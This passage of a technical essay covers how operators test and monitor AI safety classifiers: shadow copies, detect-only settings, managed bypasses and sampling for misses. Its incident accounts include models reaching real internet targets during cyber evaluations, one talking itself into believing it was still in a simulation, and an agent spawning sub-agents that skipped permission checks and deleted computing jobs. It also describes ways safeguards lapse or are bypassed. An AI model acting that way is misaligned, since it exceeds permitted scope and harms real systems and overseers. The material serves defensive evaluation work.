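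The researchers first ran five candidate models on the same queries. The one they chose approved 99% to 100% of legitimate queries but also 15% of an adversarial set. Another candidate approved only 7% of the adversarial set, but it was too slow for them, typically taking 150 milliseconds rather than the chosen model's 95. By testing copies, the company learned how much detection it was giving up for speed, which it couldn't have learned from the deployed model alone.

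They then built a benchmark and used 2,000 of its messages, about half of them violations, for their main comparison. With only a general description of the agent, the guardrail wrongly approved 25.0% of the violations. With a list of permitted requests that the researchers had refined by studying its mistakes, it approved 4.7%. The share of legitimate messages it blocked hardly changed, at about 3.6%. Because they had refined the list on the same messages, they repeated the test, refining the list on one half of the benchmark and testing it on the other. Accuracy on the unseen half was 96.0%, almost the same as the 95.9% on the full set, so overfitting to those messages doesn't explain the gain. The messages could still differ from real traffic, since a language model and fixed templates produced most of them.

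At Uber, a new list must first pass tests on clear-cut cases, on attacks and difficult boundary cases, and on a sample of live traffic. After a human review, the list runs in shadow on sampled traffic, then blocks in a limited rollout before it takes full effect. Uber uses the same frozen snapshot throughout, so edits made during the shadow run can't enter the version that goes live.

Pal and colleagues don't treat a disagreement between versions as an error. When a production example has no label, a stronger model judges whether the agent's rules permit the exchange, without seeing the guardrail's decision. An independent review then examines the disagreements between this judge and the guardrail, and a sample of their agreements. The sample can expose violations that both missed, but it works much better for common violations than for rare ones. In the invented service, a random sample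 of 1,000 exchanges that both versions allowed would have only a 0.4% chance of including one of the four missed demands.

Pal and colleagues report a false-block rate below 1% and a false-allow rate below 2% in production. They don't say how many exchanges these figures cover or over what period, so it's hard to know how precise the figures are. The rates may be fairly reliable for off-topic questions, which people ask often, but they would be much weaker evidence about a kind of attack that occurs a few times a year.

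The researchers also had six AI models attack the guardrail with different amounts of inside knowledge. Even when the attackers had the exact list of permitted requests, the guardrail blocked over 85% of the attacks from the most capable model. A copy suits this kind of test because few operators would want to give that list to people attacking a public service. But the result is hard to interpret because the attacking models refused to write between 17% and 71% of the first attacks.

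### Detect-only settings

Cloud providers also let customers set a filter to report what it detects without blocking it. This is a convenient way to try out a filter before an application opens to the public, or to run a second filter beside one that still blocks. Using this setting on the only live filter bypasses its protection, even if the operator thinks of it as a test.

Amazon calls this detect mode. AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* explains that the guardrail takes no action and lists its detections in a trace returned with the response. AWS's launch announcement, *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces new capabilities to safely build generative AI applications* (2025), presented the mode as a way to preview results before deployment, and it is safe for that purpose. The newer documentation recommends it for testing "without impacting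 the customer experience". But in an application that is already public, customers would receive the harmful answers that the guardrail would otherwise have blocked. An operator can avoid this by leaving the live guardrail on and sending a copy of each text to a second one through the standalone call.

Microsoft's *How to configure content filters with Azure AI Foundry* states that Azure's "Annotate only" setting disables blocking, and that customers need Microsoft's approval to use it with OpenAI's models. When a customer requests approval, Microsoft can ask what will protect users while blocking is off.

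Operators can use the same reports more safely by measuring what a stricter setting would block while leaving the existing blocks in place. Microsoft's *Content filtering annotations* explains that Azure can report a severity level even for content the customer has chosen not to block. An operator that blocks medium and high severity can therefore count how much low-severity content a stricter setting would stop.

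Google's version is Model Armor's "Inspect only" mode, which Google Cloud's *Configure floor settings* defines as detecting violations without blocking them. Floor settings are the minimum protection for a whole project, and the documented command that applies them to Gemini models turns on inspect-only mode. Customers have to run a second command to start blocking. They also have to turn on logging to see the results, so someone who ran only the first command could have no blocking and no record of what Model Armor would have blocked. Any separate safety filters they had configured for Gemini would still run. Templates, which apply to individual requests, block by default, according to Google Cloud's *Model Armor v1 API*.

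| Access point | What the tester gets | Does protection stay on? |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon, ApplyGuardrail | Decision of a named guardrail version | Yes, if the live guardrail keeps blocking |
| Amazon, InvokeGuardrailChecks | Scores, without the customer's saved settings | Yes, if the live guardrail keeps blocking |
| Amazon, detect mode | Detections in a trace | Not on the only live guardrail |
| Azure, annotate only | Detections in the response | Not from that filter |
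| Azure, annotations with blocking on | Severity levels, including those not blocked | Yes, at the levels still set to block |
| Google, Model Armor endpoint | Detections under a chosen template | Yes, if the live connection keeps blocking |
| Google, inspect only | Detections in a log | Only from other filters |

### Whether the copy matches the live layer

People who prefer live tests object that a copy can pass while the live layer fails, because the two may differ in ways nobody has noticed. For instance, Model Armor can scan documents and images through its standalone endpoint, but only text through its connection to Gemini models on the Agent Platform. A tester could submit a harmful PDF to the endpoint, see Model Armor detect it, and wrongly conclude that the live application would detect it too.

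Length limits can cause a similar error. Uber's live system rejects any prompt above 4,096 tokens before the classifier processes it, which affects 2.1% of production traffic. A copy without that limit would score those prompts normally, so its results wouldn't show that the live system rejects them. Settings, model versions and routes can differ too, as they did on Anthropic's contractor platforms.

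Supporters of copies can answer part of this objection with fingerprints. A fingerprint is a short string that a program computes from a file, and it almost certainly changes if anything in the file changes. The operator computes fingerprints for the classifier's weights (the numbers it learned in training), threshold, length limit and other settings in both the copy and the live layer, then compares them. The operator should take the live fingerprints from what the running system has loaded, because an engineer may have updated a file without restarting the software that uses it. Customers of a cloud provider usually can't inspect the weights, but they can compare version names and settings.

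Matching fingerprints don't show that traffic reaches the classifier or that a high score leads to a block. The operator can check both by sending a few identical test cases through the copy and the live system. If the copy scores a case at 0.71 and the live system scores it at 0.64, the two differ in some way, even though both would block it at a threshold of 0.6. If the tester can see only decisions, not scores, cases that score close to the threshold are the most useful.

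Choosing the cases at random would be a mistake. If the two systems handle 2.1% of requests differently, as they might with Uber's length limit, 20 random cases have about a 65% chance (0.979²⁰) of missing the difference. One deliberately long case would reveal it. The operator should also include a document if customers can upload documents, and send at least one case along every route that customers use. An operator that tests mostly on a copy therefore still needs some tests on the live path, but a few dozen well-chosen cases may be enough to check that the copy matches the live system.

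## The case for switching a layer off under controls

Sending test cases through a safety layer, live or in a copy, shows how the layer handles them but not how much harm a miss could do. To find that out, someone has to use the model with the layer off, as participants did in Anthropic's two-day trial of Claude Opus 4. People who favor such tests argue that operators need this information and that other industries have suspended safety devices for testing for decades. AI companies also routinely switch layers off for other reasons, so they need a way to manage bypasses whether or not they use them for tests.

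### What a working layer hides

Even Anthropic's finding that its classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4% depended on first attacking the unprotected model.

A working layer can also hide faults in the layer behind it. Suppose an operator sends 100 harmful test cases through a classifier that blocks 95 of them, so that only five complete answers reach the offline monitor. If the monitor flags all five, the operator has learned very little, because a monitor that misses 45% of such answers would still flag all five about one time in twenty. If the operator suspends the classifier for the test account, all 100 answers reach the monitor. A monitor that misses just 3% would flag all 100 about one time in twenty.

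A copy of the monitor could score the same 100 answers without any bypass, but it couldn't show whether the alerts reach the right people or whether those people can handle 100 alerts in a day.

A bypass can also test whether anyone notices that a layer is off. If an engineer, with permission, suspends a classifier on one route and no alarm follows, an accidental shutdown there would probably go unnoticed too. If the test cases get the same answers whether the classifier is on or off, it may not have been protecting that route.

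### How plants manage a bypass

IEC 61511, the international standard for safety systems in the process industries, lets a plant keep running with a safety device in bypass only if a hazard analysis shows that a compensating measure gives enough protection in the meantime. For example, an operator might watch the pressure gauge and shut the plant down by hand. Someone also has to authorise the bypass, and the plant logs it. Engineers set its time limit in advance. A light or alarm in the control room stays on until the device is back in service, so the next shift knows about the bypass.

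The compensating measure has to work as fast as the danger develops. A person can stand in for a pressure sensor if the pressure takes twenty minutes to become dangerous, but not if it takes two seconds. An output classifier can stop an answer within a token or so, so a reviewer who reads the log the next morning cannot replace it. Operators therefore need other measures, such as limiting who can use the route or deleting every answer before anyone can read it.

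Nuclear plants build in spare channels so that technicians can test one while the others stay in service. Many reactor protection systems measure each important quantity with four separate channels and shut the reactor down when any two detect danger. A technician can put the channel under test in bypass, and the system then needs two of the remaining three. The technician can also put it in trip, which makes the system treat that channel as already detecting danger, so any one of the other three can shut down the reactor.

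Suppose each channel independently misses 5% of dangerous conditions, far more than a real channel would. With all four in service, the system fails to act in about 0.05% of dangerous conditions. This rises to 0.73% with one channel in bypass and falls to about 0.01% with one in trip. But with one channel in trip, a single false alarm from another channel stops the reactor.

Engineers have the same choice with some AI safety layers. If they suspend the probe in Cunningham and colleagues' two-stage system so that it flags nothing, the route is unprotected. If they make it flag everything instead, the second stage examines every exchange and no protection is lost. The probe normally escalated about 5.5% of traffic, so the second stage would do about 18 times its usual work. That might be too expensive for the public service but affordable on a route that only testers use.

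Putting a device back into service can also go wrong. Eight minutes into the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, an operator found two closed valves that should have been letting emergency water through to the steam generators. Staff had closed them for a test two days earlier and most likely never reopened them. A maintenance tag covered one of the lights that showed their position. The presidential commission that investigated the accident concluded that the closed valves had not significantly affected its outcome, but the plant had probably run for two days without a safety system that everyone believed was ready.

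### What a bypass does to the miss rate

Suppose an AI system has two layers, either of which can block an answer, and each misses 5% of demands. If their misses are independent, the share that gets past both is

0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025

or 0.25%. While one layer is in bypass, the miss rate is 5%, which is twenty times higher.

A short bypass barely changes the average. There are about 730 hours in a month, so a bypass of one hour a month raises the average miss rate to

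0.25% + (5% − 0.25%)/730 ≈ 0.257%

This assumes that demands arrive at random, as they would if nobody outside the company knew about the bypass. An attacker who knows the hour can wait for it, and each attempt then has a 5% chance of getting through rather than 0.25%. If one demand in ten falls within that hour, the average rises to about 0.73%, nearly three times the original 0.25%. Operators can reduce this danger by varying the time and keeping it secret. Suspending the layer only on a route closed to the public is much safer, as long as outsiders can't get onto it.

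Two layers rarely miss independently, especially if their developers trained them on similar examples.

| Share of one layer's misses that the other also misses | Miss rate, both on | Miss rate, one in bypass | Increase | Average if one demand in ten falls in the bypass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (independent) | 0.25% | 5% | 20 times | 0.73% |
| 20% | 1% | 5% | 5 times | 1.4% |
| 50% | 2.5% | 5% | 2 times | 2.75% |
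| 100% | 5% | 5% | None | 5% |

A bypass removes less protection in the lower rows, but only because the second layer was already adding less. An operator who wrongly assumes that the layers' misses are independent will overestimate both how safe the system is and how much protection a bypass removes. Comparing the two layers' misses on the same test cases would give a better estimate.

A backup classifier doesn't help if one setting turns off both it and the main classifier, even if the two are very different. Engineers call this a common-cause failure.

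### Eleven months without biological classifiers

One setting disabled two protections on Anthropic's human feedback platforms, where outside contractors talk to its models and rate the answers. The company disclosed this in its *Risk Report* of August 2026, and The Next Web gives a detailed account. Anthropic first deployed models with blocking classifiers for biological weapons in May 2025. From then until April 2026, the classifiers blocked nothing on these platforms, because a software flag meant only for internal use had turned the blocking off.

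The flag also stopped the system from logging what the classifiers detected, so the only way to find a dangerous exchange was to search the raw transcripts.

About 50,000 people used these platforms and generated around 133 million exchanges. Most users could hold open-ended conversations with the models rather than just rate a fixed set of answers. Outside vendors had vetted the users, but Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité* (2026) reports that many of these vendors could not have screened out even a low-level malicious actor. Anthropic acknowledged that such a person could probably have got a job with one of the vendors before April 2026.

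After discovering the gap, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 search everything the contractors had written during those months for harmful biological content. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams, who used the same infrastructure, had produced 757 of them. Another 378 came from red-teaming exercises, in which people try to provoke harmful answers. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found a handful of conversations that could have served good or bad ends, but no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

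This is fairly good evidence against large-scale misuse, but weaker evidence that nobody misused the models at all, because Sonnet 5 also misses some cases. At the 0.05% flag rate of Cunningham and colleagues' system, 133 million exchanges would produce about 66,500 flags. The comparison is rough, since one transcript can contain many exchanges, but the review probably used a much stricter standard for flagging. Anthropic could estimate how much the review missed by checking what share of the biological red-teaming transcripts Sonnet 5 flagged, because it knows those were attempts to get harmful answers.

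Outside checks on this part of the *Risk Report* are limited. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed a different part. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on the company's internal version of the document. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can request an external review of the whole report, but The Next Web noted in August that the Trust had not requested one.

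The gap also led Anthropic to revise an earlier safety assessment. In February 2026, while the classifiers were still off, it had rated the risk from its models in this area as very low without considering the contractor platforms. It has since raised that rating to low. It also thinks the discovery means there is an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". That is reasonable, because its usual checks missed a route without classifiers for eleven months and may have missed others.

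In April 2026, an outsider tipped off Anthropic about another incident on the same platforms. A few contractors at data-labelling vendors had exploited a flaw to get an API key, a credential that lets software use a model directly, and used it to reach models outside their assigned work. They had access for several weeks. For about two of those weeks, they could use Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, with no biological classifiers set to block content. Anthropic cut off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it and fixed the flaw the same day. The contractors did not get the model's weights or any customer data.

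Anthropic had decided who could use Mythos Preview without those classifiers, but the flaw behind the API-key incident let in people it had not chosen. An operator who relies on restricted access to compensate for a bypass therefore has to test the access restrictions as well.

### Which tests would have found the gap

Tests through the public API would have passed throughout the eleven months. Ordinary customers' requests didn't carry the internal flag, so the classifiers examined them and blocked them if necessary. Anthropic's regular comparison of three customer routes would have missed the gap for the same reason, and so would paid hackers attacking the public system. Tests on a copy of the classifier would also have passed, unless the copy had the contractor platforms' settings.

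Sending a test case through a contractor's account would have revealed the fault, and so would counting the flags from each route. At the 0.05% rate, the contractor platforms should have produced about 200 flags a day. Even at a tenth of that rate, they should have produced about 20, and the chance of a day with none would have been around one in 500 million. An alarm triggered by a day without flags would therefore have worked from the start.

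A planned bypass would also have found the gap, though less directly. An engineer trying to suspend the classifiers on the contractor platforms would have found them already off, or seen that suspending them made no difference. But anyone who knew enough to plan the bypass could have sent a test case instead, at less risk. The gap is therefore a weak argument for switching layers off to find missing ones.

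It is a much stronger argument for managing bypasses. People who distrust bypasses can point out that the flag was itself one, and that its use had spread well beyond its purpose. Supporters can answer that the flag lacked nearly every control a plant would have used.

| Control in a plant | On the contractor platforms |
|---|---|
| Authorisation for a particular device and purpose | A flag meant for internal use applied to about 50,000 outside contractors |
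| Time limit | The blocking stayed off for eleven months |
| Visible alarm | The flag also turned off the logging |
| Compensating measure | Screening by vendors, which was often too weak |
| Other channels stay in service | Later review depended on flags that the system never recorded |

I think both sides have a point here.

The controls would probably have exposed the flag within weeks, but only if someone had recognised it as a bypass and logged it.

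### Evaluations without cyber safeguards

In the contractor case, the classifiers were off by mistake. In mid-2026, several incidents occurred in tests where they were off on purpose.

Before releasing a model, companies test how well it can attack computer systems. The public version has classifiers that block work such as writing malware, so a test with the classifiers on would measure them rather than the model. Evaluators therefore use a version with reduced safeguards and usually compensate by running it in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that keeps the model away from real systems.

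On July 30, 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during such tests. Anthropic explained in August that an outside evaluator's environment was supposed to have no internet access, but someone had configured it wrongly, so the models didn't have to break out of it.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported a different kind of incident on August 4, in which it had deliberately given the models internet access. According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the institute ran one challenge 122 times on several models between July 25 and 28. In ten of the runs, a model acted on its own against real targets on the internet. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which was also running without its cyber classifiers.

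Ten runs out of 122 is about 8%, but all of them used the same challenge, so the rate could be very different on a different one. Even a far lower rate would matter, because evaluators run these tests many thousands of times. If a model did something harmful in one run out of 10,000 on average, there would be a 63% chance of at least one harmful run in 10,000.

The missing classifiers and the open sandboxes contributed in different ways. The classifiers would probably have blocked some of the harmful actions, since they are designed to block that kind of work. Finding out how many would require repeating the runs with the classifiers on and the targets simulated. But leaving them on would have defeated the purpose of the tests, so the evaluators knowingly accepted the drawback of turning them off.

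In Anthropic's three incidents, the compensating measure failed. With the classifiers off, the company relied mainly on the configuration of the environment, and when that was wrong, little else kept the model from reaching real systems. A closed sandbox would have prevented these incidents even without classifiers. In the institute's tests, the evaluators had opened the connection deliberately, so there was no configuration mistake to correct. Protection depended on noticing when a model left its task and stopping it in time, and in ten runs nothing stopped the model before it acted.

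Even a correctly configured sandbox can fail. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had escaped a sealed sandbox through a previously unknown vulnerability. An operator who switches off the classifiers therefore needs more than one other protection, just as a plant needs more than one spare channel in case one fails during a test.

The models' own judgment was not a reliable substitute. Evaluators had told Anthropic's models that their environments were simulations without internet access. When the models found evidence to the contrary, they may have interpreted it to fit that belief, though Anthropic is still investigating. A follow-up letter to Anthropic from Rep. Casar's office in the US House of Representatives quotes the company's account of one case. Mythos 5 correctly recognised that its action would be a real attack if the environment were real, then convinced itself that it was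 still in a simulation.

According to the same letter, the earliest of the three incidents was in April 2026, and nobody noticed it until July. OpenAI disclosed its own failure on July 21, and two days later Anthropic started to search the transcripts of its past evaluations. Before that, it had monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time, but for most it had only reviewed a sample of transcripts automatically afterward. So the bypass lacked effective monitoring as well as a working sandbox.

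### What Anthropic asks of its partners

After the incidents, Anthropic paused external cyber evaluations of unreleased models. It resumed them after asking every organisation that tests such models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices that Anthropic also follows internally.

By default, the tests have to run in a hardened sandbox whose only outside connection is to the model itself. Partners should verify this before every evaluation. They should also have the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox beforehand, without internet access and under close human supervision. The model should be told to stop and report if it finds a way out. If a test needs the internet, Anthropic and the partner first work out whether they can reliably detect and halt a run that exceeds its permitted scope.

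Other practices deal with how the model understands its task. Partners should check that each challenge has a solution, because models that can't complete a task often look for other ways to do it. The prompt should state which targets and actions are permitted, and express limits as instructions rather than descriptions of the environment. If someone has left a connection open, "You should not access the internet" still applies, but "You do not have internet access" is false and may lead the model to doubt whether anything else it encounters is real.

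Finally, partners should run a monitor that checks the model's actions against the permitted scope, alerts a person when the model exceeds it, and ends the run. Anthropic has built a classifier for its own evaluations that blocks escape attempts before they are carried out. Blocking is much closer to a plant's compensating measure than reviewing transcripts weeks later, because it can prevent the harm.

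These practices would address the known causes of the July incidents, but it is too early to tell how well partners will carry them out. The practices also include no fixed end date for a partner's reduced safeguards and no test to confirm that normal safeguards have been restored. A partner who finishes an evaluation in a week may not need the same access a month later.

Anthropic's older rules for vetted access had a similar weakness. Under its October 2024 plan, Anthropic would judge potential partners by their overall trustworthiness and the benefits of their intended use. An honest organisation with a valuable project can meet both criteria and still leave a sandbox open. Vetting makes deliberate misuse of the model less likely, but when the model can act on its own, the operator also has to check the partner's technical setup.

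The question also applies to users who aren't evaluators. Mythos 5 has the same weights as the publicly available Fable 5, according to rud.is. Fable 5 has broader blocking classifiers, while Anthropic offers Mythos 5 by invitation to organisations that do defensive security work. These organisations work with reduced safeguards routinely rather than for a short test, so the usual time limit on a bypass doesn't suit them well. Anthropic is preparing separate practices for them. Requiring each organisation to renew its access regularly could serve part of the purpose of a time limit.

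### Designing a bypass that ends

One rule operators can draw from these cases is to keep blocking and logging separate, so that no single setting turns off both. A classifier whose blocking is suspended can still score and record exchanges, much as it would in detect-only mode. If the contractor platforms had worked this way, Anthropic would have had a list of flagged exchanges to review instead of 133 million raw ones.

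Another incident at Anthropic shows why losing a record matters. An employee whose AI use the company did not log gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions caused the agent to start other agents that skipped the usual permission checks and were not covered by offline monitoring either. Staff found out when one of these agents deleted a large number of computing jobs. According to rud.is, Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but cannot confirm this because it has no monitoring record.

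Those old instructions had stayed in effect after they were no longer needed, and the contractor platforms' flag had likewise spread beyond its original purpose. Bypasses should therefore expire automatically. Suppose engineers plan a one-hour bypass each month, forget to end one in a hundred, and don't notice until the next one a month later. Each forgotten bypass lasts about 730 hours, which adds an average of 7.3 hours per planned bypass. In the example of two independent layers, this would raise the average miss rate from 0.257% to about 0.30%. If every bypass ended automatically after two hours, forgetting to end one would have a negligible effect.

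A 30-day limit on the contractor platforms' flag would have forced someone to renew it about eleven times. This might not have been enough, because people who renew a setting every month can start to do so without thinking. The renewal request should therefore state how many people and exchanges the bypass currently covers. A manager who expected a few dozen internal testers would probably question a figure of 50,000.

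Operators also need a list of every route to the model, including those for contractors, evaluators and staff. To check that the list is complete, they can compare the number of tokens the models generated in a day with the number the classifiers scored. This is more reliable than asking each team for its routes, because teams may have forgotten some. If the models generated 100 billion tokens and the classifiers scored 98 billion, the approved bypasses should account for the other 2 billion. If they account for only 1 billion, the list is probably missing a route, or a known route has a fault.

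Ending a bypass in the settings doesn't prove that the layer is working again, so the operator should send the same test case before, during and after the bypass. The classifier should block it the first time, let it through while suspended, and block it again at the end. If the first request gets an answer, the layer was already failing. If the second is blocked, the bypass did not take effect and the results from that period are unusable. If the last gets an answer, the operator should close the route until engineers have restored the layer.

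## The case for measuring misses in real traffic

When a classifier blocks the same test case before and after a bypass, the operator knows that it is working again, but only for the kind of request the tester thought of. Most of the tests described so far share this limit. People who favor measuring misses in real traffic argue that this measurement is based on what users actually do rather than what testers imagine.

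The two can differ a lot. In a threat intelligence report from September, Anthropic (2026) describes people who misused Claude between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic considers AI more dangerous for its use throughout an attack, where it lets attackers work faster, on more targets and with fewer resources, than for its ability to produce large numbers of exploits, programs that take advantage of software flaws. Many commentators worry mainly about exploits. A tester who shared their view would write many test cases about exploits and few about the other stages of an attack.

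Operators can also measure misses in real traffic without changing the safety layer. They work from the log, so they don't have to suspend a classifier or send dangerous requests through the public service.

The operator can also use each miss it finds to improve the classifier. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes an experiment with about 16,000 prompts from people attacking an earlier system. The company had language models write variations on the attacks in the earlier half, then trained a classifier on them. The success rate of attacks in the later half fell from 11% to 0.53%. Making the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took another hour or two, although putting it into service could take days. The new classifier also had a higher false alarm rate on one set of difficult biology questions, up from 17.9% to 21.5%. The attackers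 were testers rather than ordinary users, so the experiment shows how much known misses can improve a classifier but not how to find misses in traffic.

### Reading a random sample

Lawyers face a similar problem in large lawsuits, where they use software to pick out the relevant documents from a collection. To check what the software missed, they read a random sample of the documents it rejected, which is called an elusion test. Suppose the software rejects 100,000 documents, and 15 of a random 1,500 turn out to be relevant. That is 1%, so the software probably missed about 1,000 relevant documents. If it correctly picked out 9,000, it found about 90% of all the relevant documents.

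Social platforms call their version prevalence sampling. Facebook and YouTube have reviewers label a random sample of views, then publish the estimated share that went to content that breaks their rules. They count views rather than posts because a post can do more harm when more people see it. For some of the rarest kinds of violating content, Facebook has published only an upper limit on that share.

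Dangerous requests to an AI system can be far rarer still. Suppose a large service handles 10 million exchanges a day, of which 100 are demands, and its classifier catches 90. A random sample of 10,000 unflagged exchanges then contains on average

10,000 × 10/10,000,000 = 0.01

of the ten misses. Reviewers who read 10,000 exchanges every day would find one miss about every 100 days.

A sample without any misses is weak evidence that the classifier works. If a random sample of *n* exchanges contains no misses, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. For 10,000 exchanges, that is 0.03%, or 3,000 misses a day. The result would be consistent with both a classifier that catches 90 demands and misses 10 and one that catches 90 and misses 3,000.

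Reviewers also make mistakes. If they wrongly label one harmless exchange in 1,000 as harmful, they will report ten misses in the sample, and the operator will estimate 10,000 misses a day instead of ten. A second reviewer should check every apparent miss, which takes little time because there are so few.

A sample can easily miss rare events, as Anthropic's cyber evaluations show. According to thezvi, the company's models had unintended internet access 141,006 times, and only three of these led to the intrusions it disclosed in July 2026. A random sample of 10,000 would have had about a 20% chance of including at least one of the three. Anthropic found them through a large-scale search of its transcripts.

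Operators can do much better by sampling more heavily where misses are likely. Suppose a simple filter picks out 100,000 unflagged exchanges about biology, chemistry or weapons, and nine of the ten misses are among them. A sample of 10,000 from this group contains 0.9 misses on average, 90 times as many as before. Since reviewers read a tenth of the group, each miss they find counts as ten in the estimate. In a month they would find about 27 misses and estimate a total of 270, give or take about 100.

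The tenth miss is among the other 9.9 million exchanges, and a sample of those of any practical size will almost never include it. If the filter excluded it because nobody expected that kind of misuse, it is the kind of miss that reviewing real traffic was meant to find.

### A slower and stronger second classifier

An operator can also have a second classifier score every unflagged exchange, then ask people to read only those with high scores. This resembles a shadow run, except that the second classifier isn't a candidate to replace the live one, so it can be slower and stronger. In May 2025, Anthropic hoped to use its offline classifiers this way, to find jailbreaks already in use or to measure how often people discovered new ones.

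Reviewers would still have a lot to read. If the second classifier flags 0.05% of traffic, as Cunningham and colleagues' system does, it produces 5,000 flags a day in the invented service. Suppose these include 80 demands, of which the live classifier has already blocked 72. Reviewers might have to read almost 5,000 exchanges to find the other eight. A large company could afford this but might reasonably spend the money elsewhere.

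The second classifier also needs testing, because it too can fail without anyone noticing. In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, Leong (2026) tried using reasoning models, which generate hidden reasoning before they answer, to score prompts for harm. With a limit of 16 tokens, three of these models returned no valid scores in 100 attempts because they reached the limit before answering. The monitoring software then recorded a default score instead of an error. Operators should count an empty response as a monitor failure, not as a harmless exchange.

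Coverage can be uneven too. Anthropic checks its own staff's use with two offline monitors, which cover different kinds of traffic at different sampling rates. rud.is reports that one of them uses Claude Opus 4.6 to check all the extended-thinking output from common agent software, but without the requests that led to it. This monitor might miss harm that is apparent only from the request, as the first-generation output classifier did.

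### Estimating what both classifiers miss

The second classifier found eight demands that the first had missed, but both may have missed others. Ecologists face a similar problem when they estimate the number of fish in a lake. They catch some, mark them, release them, and later count how many fish in a second catch have marks.

Let *n*₁ and *n*₂ be the numbers of demands that the two classifiers catch, and *m* the number that both catch. In the example, the first classifier caught 72 of the 80 demands that the second found, or 90%. If it catches the same share of all demands, its 90 catches are 90% of the total. The estimated total is therefore

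*n*₁*n*₂/*m* = 90 × 80/72 = 100

The first classifier missed ten of these. Reviewers have read eight of them, and the other two are an estimate of how many both classifiers missed. The operator doesn't need to know in advance how many demands there were to make this estimate.

The method assumes the classifiers miss demands independently. If they share blind spots, the second will mostly find demands that the first has already caught. For example, both might catch 78 of the same 100 demands.

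| | Independent misses | Shared blind spots |
|---|---|---|
| Caught by the first classifier | 90 | 90 |
| Caught by the second classifier | 80 | 80 |
| Caught by both | 72 | 78 |
| Caught only by the second | 8 | 2 |
| Missed by both | 2 | 8 |
| Estimated total | 100 | about 92 |
| Estimated misses of the first | 10 | about 2 |
| Actual misses of the first | 10 | 10 |

The first classifier's miss rate now appears to be about 2.5% instead of 10%. The error is dangerous because the operator sees the two classifiers agree and may conclude that both work well.

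Overestimates are much smaller than underestimates. With 100 demands and these catches, the two classifiers must catch at least 70 of the same demands, which gives an estimate of 103. They can catch as many as 80 of the same demands, which gives an estimate of 90 and makes the first classifier look perfect. An operator should therefore treat the estimate as closer to a minimum than to a best guess.

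One way to check for shared blind spots is to run the second classifier on attacks known to have beaten the first. In the left-hand column, the second classifier catches 80% of demands, whether or not the first caught them. In the right-hand column, it catches 87% of the demands the first caught but only 20% of those the first missed. In 2025, Anthropic planned a similar test, running its monitoring classifiers on traffic from its bug bounty program, which pays hackers for jailbreaks, to assess how well the classifiers identified people who had got past the real-time defenses. These known misses would all come from paid hackers working on a few fixed questions, so the second classifier could do well on them and still miss other people's attacks.

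### Reports from outside

Some evidence of misses comes from people outside Anthropic. The company's bounty program paid between $1,500 and $26,000 in May 2025, before the maximum was raised, and has since averaged more than 100 active hackers a month. The hackers' attacks are still invented, though not by Anthropic's own testers. Anthropic also pays threat intelligence firms to search forums and black markets for jailbreaks and for leaked API keys from organisations with exemptions.

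By February 2026, Anthropic knew of no publicly available jailbreak that worked on most of the dangerous questions its classifiers cover. The threat intelligence firms had found none in private spaces either, but Anthropic acknowledged that the firms may not have gotten into the places where people share jailbreaks. Hackers and outside testers had reported some jailbreaks privately, and Anthropic had taken longer to fix these than it had hoped.

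This is fairly good evidence about public jailbreaks, because Anthropic counts a jailbreak as public only if an ordinary internet search can find it. It is much weaker evidence about private ones, because someone with a working jailbreak and a serious purpose has good reason to keep it secret.

A lack of reports can also mean that hackers haven't looked hard enough. Anthropic compared an automated attack system with the bounties it ran on its biological classifiers between April and September 2026. Across eight questions and three generations of classifiers, the system matched or beat the best human submission in all 24 comparisons. It needed 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties ran for weeks to months. Bounty reports alone would therefore not have revealed that stronger attacks were possible.

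### Anthropic's scheme for continuing review

In May 2025, Anthropic combined these sources of evidence in a plan to keep checking its safeguards after release. It would look for signs that its products protected users inconsistently, that jailbreaks had become public, or that its classifiers no longer covered the relevant dangers. It would assess the classifiers' coverage by consulting experts and monitoring how people used its models. It would also check whether black markets paid more for jailbreaks than its bounty did.

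Under the plan, if Anthropic learned of a change that could seriously weaken its case for the safeguards, the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees its safety policy, would investigate and take corrective action within 30 days. The company would reassess the whole case at least once a year. Its policy at the time also required it to specify in advance what evidence would show that the system was operating within acceptable risk. This rule is useful because people who choose a standard after seeing the results can usually find one that the system meets.

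Anthropic made one prediction that outsiders can compare with later results. It expected highly effective public jailbreaks to be available on no more than 10 to 20% of days. In February 2026, it reported knowing of none over more than six months, which was better than it had predicted.

But by then the company was placing less emphasis on offline monitoring for chemical and biological misuse, so most of the remaining plan depended on test prompts and outside reports. These can reveal a jailbreak that somebody publishes or sells, but not one that a user keeps private. Anthropic's voluntary commitments still include updating its classifiers based on how people use its models, so it has not stopped learning from traffic altogether.

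The plan also missed one route, the contractor platforms, and reviewing traffic cannot catch failures in traffic that the review leaves out. When Anthropic stated in February that it periodically listed its deployed models across its products to check that it could still protect them, those platforms had been without biological classifiers for about nine months.

### Drift alarms

Searching for misses is slow, so an operator may also want an automatic warning that something has changed. A drift alarm can provide this by comparing the classifier's recent scores with earlier ones. It needs no human labels, so it can run continuously.

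In Leong's version, the software keeps the latest 100 or 200 scores and compares them with a fixed reference set. For each possible score *x*, it computes *F*(*x*), the share of scores at or below *x*, in both sets. It then takes the largest difference:

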